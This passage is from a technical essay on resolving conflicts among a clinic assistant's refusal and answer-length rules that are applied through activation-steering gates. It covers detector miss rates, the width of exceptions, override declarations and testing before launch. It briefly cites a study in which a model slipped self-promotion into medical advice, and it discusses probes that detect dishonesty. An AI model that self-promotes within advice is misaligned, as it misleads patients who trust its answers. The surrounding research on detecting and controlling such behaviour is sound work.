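Feedback can also undo an exception. If R1 tracks a refusal target of +4 and R2 subtracts 4 units of refusal at one layer, R1's controller measures a shortfall at the next layer and adds the refusal back. Resisting disturbances is normally a strength of feedback control, but here the controller resists the exception. Someone has to decide that R2 prevails before the controller receives its target, and the logics address that decision.

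Changing the steering strength gradually also doesn't ensure that behaviour changes gradually. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, the code-block marks went from always present to always absent over a narrow range of strengths. Refusal may have a similar threshold. If so, a model steered to a compromise between R1 and R2 would refuse some burned-hand questions and answer others, depending on small differences in wording.

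The objection is more convincing for R4 and R5. Answer length varies continuously, and the clinic may accept a medium-length answer for the ten-year-old. If so, the engineer can balance the two rules by experiment. The engineer needs to rank them only if the staff would reject that compromise.

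## Resolving a small rule set step by step

The clinic can decide which of its rules prevails before the software adds any vector. We developed the procedure below by combining findings from the logics and the steering experiments, and we know of no experiment that tests it as a whole. We list the conflicts, decide each one, and turn the decisions into gates.

### Listing and deciding the conflicts

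Five rules make ten pairs. Three of the conflicts are familiar: R1 with R2, R2 with R3, and R4 with R5.

Read literally, both refusing rules also contradict both length rules, because the assistant can't refuse a question and also answer it. For example, an adult who asks how many statins to take triggers R1, which requires a refusal, and R5, which requires a long, detailed answer. These four pairs bring the number that can fire together and conflict to seven. Exception closure requires specificity to order all seven.

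| Pair | Ordered by specificity? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Yes, R2 adds "first aid" | R2 prevails |
| R2 and R3 | Yes, R3 adds "pet" | R3 prevails |
| R1 or R3 with R4 or R5 | No | Length rules apply only to answers |
| R4 and R5 | No | The clinic has to choose |

The third row is easy to decide, since nobody wrote R5 to permit answers that R1 forbids. But the engineer has to build that decision into the gates. Otherwise the "long" vector also acts on refusals, and a long refusal might contain the dose.

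The clinic could write down a priority between R4 and R5. If R4 outranks R5, the engineer changes R5's condition to "a dosage question from someone who doesn't seem to be a child". The two rules can no longer fire together, so they pass the test.

The clinic could instead write a new rule, R6, for the overlap, such as telling a child who asks about a dose to fetch an adult. That is probably more useful than an answer of any length. Adding R6 alone doesn't make the rules pass, because R4 and R5 can still fire together and neither extends the other. The engineer also has to exclude dosage questions from R4 and children from R5.

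Madzime and Meyer start with a similar pair of rules, "fever predicts infection" and "rash predicts allergy", and replace the second with "fever and rash predict allergy". This orders the pair, but a patient with only a rash no longer gets a prediction. The same repair would not suit the clinic, because if R5 were narrowed to children who ask about doses, adults who ask about doses would lose their long answers.

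If the staff can't agree, the software can close both gates and flag the question for a nurse. In the calculation below, R4 outranks R5.

### Turning the decisions into gates

Let c₁ to c₅ be 1 if the software detects "medical", "first aid", "pet", "child" and "dosage" respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. The gates are

g₁ = c₁(1 − c₂)

g₂ = c₁c₂(1 − c₃)

g₃ = c₁c₂c₃

a = 1 − g₁ − g₃

g₄ = ac₄

g₅ = ac₅(1 − c₄)

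The number a is 0 when a refusing rule prevails and 1 otherwise. At most one of g₁, g₂ and g₃ can be 1, so a defeated rule contributes nothing to a. When R3 prevails, the refusal comes from R3 itself, and R1 stays defeated. This calculation expresses Delgrande and Schaub's compiled specificity as arithmetic.

The software should round each reading to 0 or 1 before multiplying. Three readings of 0.8 multiply to 0.51, so R3 would get only about half its push even though each of its conditions probably holds.

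Let r be the refusal direction and ℓ a "long" direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. R1 and R3 add 4r, R2 adds −4r, R4 adds −4ℓ and R5 adds 4ℓ.

| Question | Conditions detected | Push with compiled gates | Push with plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult asks how many statins to take | Medical, dosage | 4r | 4r + 4ℓ |
| An adult asks about a father's burned hand | Medical, first aid | −4r | 0 |
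| An adult asks about a burned dog | Medical, first aid, pet | 4r | 4r |
| A ten-year-old asks how much allergy syrup to give after a bee sting | Medical, first aid, child, dosage | −4r − 4ℓ | 0 |

Plain addition gives the right push for the dog only because two pushes towards refusal outweigh one equal push against it. For the burned hand and the bee sting, the sum is zero, so the model behaves as if the clinic had no rules.

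A drawback of the compiled gates is that R2's full −4r now reaches the activations, where it may also weaken refusals the model learned in training. If the model already answers first-aid questions without steering, the engineer can set R2's strength to 0. The compiled gates then add nothing to the activations for the burned-hand question. With plain addition, the model would refuse that question because nothing would offset R1's 4r.

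### When a detector misses

Suppose the software has a 90% chance of detecting each condition that is present, with independent errors and no false alarms. R2 needs two conditions, so it applies to 0.9² = 81% of the questions it was written for. R3 needs three, so it applies to 0.9³ ≈ 73%. For the remaining questions, the result depends on which conditions the software misses.

| Question | Pushed towards refusing | Pushed towards answering | No push |
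|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical question | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Burned hand | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Burned dog | 81.9% | 8.1% | 10% |

R3 pushes the question about the burned dog towards refusal. If the software misses "first aid", R3 doesn't apply, but R1 takes over and also pushes towards refusal. If it misses "pet", R2 takes over, and the owner may get advice meant for people.

Refusing is the safer default when the software can't tell what kind of medical question it has, as long as every refusal gives the emergency number and the clinic's phone number. Someone the assistant wrongly refuses can still call, while someone who gets bad advice may not realise it's bad. A refusal without those numbers could delay help for a burn. The default also needs to be in the model's prompt, because all three gates depend on "medical" and none opens if the software misses it.

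The clinic can still make R2 easier to trigger. Suppose that refusing a first-aid question is L times as bad as answering an ordinary medical one, and that q is the probability that a question asks for first aid. Refusing has an expected cost of Lq and answering has an expected cost of 1 − q, so answering is better when

q > 1/(1 + L)

With L = 4, the assistant should answer whenever q exceeds 20%. Putting the emergency number in every refusal lowers L and so raises this threshold.

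The 81% and 73% assume that the detectors' errors are independent. They may not be, but correlation can't lower these figures much. Two detectors that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 80% to 90% of cases, however their errors are correlated, and three are all right in 70% to 90%. Correlation does more harm when the clinic treats agreement between detectors as proof that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that error estimates which assume independence become unreliable when models make the same mistakes. The paper compares detectors in different models, but an oddly worded message could also mislead several of the clinic's detectors at once.

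False alarms affect rules that contain "not". *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) found that language models failed on "A and B" when they rejected either part, and on "neither A nor B" when they wrongly accepted either part. R1's gate can fail in both ways, by missing "medical" or by wrongly detecting "first aid". If "first aid" has a false-alarm rate of 5%, R1 refuses 85.5% of ordinary medical questions instead of 90%.

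Measured rates vary more than this arithmetic suggests. One rule by Rozenfeld and colleagues combined "making a threat" with "taxation" and caught 86% of tax scams in English and 97% in Spanish. Another combined "building trust" with "healthcare" and caught 73% of conversations in which a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. Yet a rule with three elements caught every case of anti-LGBTQ content in English. The conversations in that study had 7 to 18 exchanges, so the system had many chances to find each element. The clinic may have only one short message to read.

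In the same experiments, Conditional Activation Steering wrongly flagged an average of 60% of the harmless conversations that Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote to closely resemble the harmful ones. The clinic should therefore measure false alarms for "first aid" on other medical questions, not on questions about opening hours. A rate measured before launch may still not hold after launch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors still have difficulty when inputs differ from those used in training.

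The "pet" detector may have few examples to learn from. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained detectors for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than equal numbers of each, raised the probability that a positive example scored higher than a negative one by about five percentage points. Doubling the positive examples with text generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real text, but using generated text to multiply them by ten or twenty made the detectors worse. The clinic could therefore start with its few messages about injured pets and use all its other messages as negative examples.

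### How wide an exception should be

Suppose R2 doesn't exist yet, and someone complains that the assistant refused to help with a burned hand. The clinic could resolve the complaint by exempting burned hands, first-aid questions, or all medical questions.

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) studies how broad an exception should be. In its example, a theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that doesn't. The useful exception covers all penguins, because exempting only the observed one leaves the theory wrong about the next, and exempting all birds discards predictions that were right.

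To test for this, they propose two lists of further cases. The transfer set contains other predictions that the exception should also withdraw, and the retention set contains predictions that it must leave in place. An exception has the right width if

predictions lost = the challenged prediction + the transfer set

For R2, the transfer set could contain refusals of questions about a scald, a nosebleed and a bee sting. The retention set could contain refusals of questions about statins, vaccine side effects and the adrenaline dose in a first-aid exam. The equation doesn't count new predictions, so the clinic should also check that the change hasn't caused new refusals.

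Cooper and colleagues' released version of DeFAb shows why the transfer set is necessary. It draws its tasks from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, and accepts any exception that fixes the observed case and preserves all other predictions. Simple programs solved all 336 test tasks because an exception that names a single entity is enough to pass. The checks do catch exceptions that are too broad. When the researchers tried a deliberately broad exception on the 36 tasks that call for one, it fixed the observed case every time but failed to preserve other predictions in 34 tasks, and the software rejected it in each of those.

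The version of DeFAb with transfer sets is still in development, so DeFAb doesn't yet show how well language models judge how broad an exception should be. A clinic that asks a model to draft its exceptions should check them against its own lists. It should also run those lists through the gates, because a detector trained mostly on messages about burns could miss a nosebleed even if the written condition is correctly "first aid".

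### Resolving conflicts outside the network

A separate program could choose the prevailing rule and tell the steering software which vector to add. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, had language models translate laws, contracts and other guidelines into programs for ErgoAI, a reasoning engine that supports exceptions. Each rule can have a label, and a separate line states which rule prevails. In their example, birds eat worms, penguins don't, and the line is

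`\overrides(penguin_rule, bird_rule)`

The clinic would declare that R2 overrides R1 and that R3 overrides R2. The program would take the detected conditions as facts and return one decision and a record of the rule that produced it. To add a rule for nurses, the engineer would write the rule and its overrides without changing the formula for g₁. With five rules, the gates are just as easy to check, but with 40, the program would be much easier to maintain. Neither the gates nor the program can correct a detector that misses "first aid".

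Automatic translation can also lose or change rules. The system keeps only the rules that compile. If it discarded R2, the assistant would refuse the burned-hand question, even though the clinic's written policy still contained the exception. A rule can also compile but be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a Dungeons & Dragons rule forbids players from willingly ending a move in a space occupied by another creature, but the resulting program allows any creature with a speed above zero to end its move in an ally's space. Because of these risks, an engineer with five rules should write the program by hand.

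The accuracy results don't show how reliable such a program would be by itself, because the language model reads the program and its output before giving the final verdict. Across several models from 2024 and early 2025, the method beat the best alternative by 4.4 percentage points on average. On questions about exceptions in contracts, it did 0.8 points worse.

Someone still has to declare the overrides unless the system derives them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) derives them from the order in which people state their instructions. If you tell someone not to cook vegetables and later tell them to help cook vegetables, the later instruction creates an exception. In the reverse order, the ban cancels the earlier instruction completely. Under this method, R2 is an exception to R1 only if the clinic issued R2 later. If the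 clinic reissued R1 ("refuse medical questions") after an annual review, R1 would cancel R2.

Olson and colleagues call the preference for the more specific instruction a "red herring". In their calculus, the more specific instruction prevails regardless of order only when the two instructions don't really conflict. For example, "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, because cooking something else satisfies both. R2 and R3 do conflict, because R2 requires an answer to every first-aid question, and answering one about a burned hand doesn't make up for refusing one about a dog.

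The result can also depend on how the engineer writes the rules. Suppose R5 is a duty to answer dosage questions at length and R4 is a ban on answering children at length. If "child" and "dosage" are the contexts in which the rules apply, both rules concern the same behaviour, "answering at length", and the later rule prevails. If they are part of the behaviour, as in "answering a child at length", the two behaviours only partly overlap, and the ban prevails in either order. The engineer could therefore decide the ten-year-old's case by choosing a notation, without noticing.

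The calculus is designed to handle a person's changes of mind without editing old instructions. The clinic's rules, however, are all meant to hold at once, so explicit overrides suit them better.

### Testing the rules before launch

The five conditions have 32 combinations. A program can check the gates for all of them instantly, but checking the replies requires real questions, and the engineer will have to write some for rare combinations. If 59 questions for one combination produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Testing all 32 combinations this way takes 1,888 replies.

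Compiled gates also allow an exact comparison of replies with and without R1. R1's gate is 0 on a burned-hand question, so the two replies should be identical if the software makes the same random choices both times. Any difference indicates an error in the software.

The clinic also needs to test behaviour that no rule mentions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how strongly steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours. A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives it an opportunity, so the test prompts should cover bookings, opening hours and requests for dangerous information. The requests for dangerous information matter most for R2, because it pushes against refusal.

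The clinic should run the same tests with its five rules written in the prompt and no steering vectors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grow with steering strength. On the two models it examined, no activation steering method balanced the intended effect against side effects better than a prompt did. If the prompt works as well as the vectors in these tests, the clinic has little reason to add them.

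Finally, the engineer should check whether the edits change the readings for later conditions by running each question with and without the vectors and comparing the values of c₁ through c₅. Reading every condition at a layer before the first edit keeps the edits from affecting readings taken from the prompt, but not those taken during the reply. The gates that Fereidouni and colleagues describe read the activations again for each new token, and by then the text includes the start of the steered reply. After two sentences of refusal, the text may no longer look medical, so R1's gate could close and the assistant could begin to answer.

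Storing the readings from the prompt prevents this, but R1 then misses medical advice that begins partway through a reply. The engineer could store all five readings and let a later reading change c₁ from 0 to 1 but never back. The stored reading for "first aid" would still keep R1 from interrupting an answer about a burn. The test replies should be long, because a short one would end before a gate that changes at the two-hundredth token.
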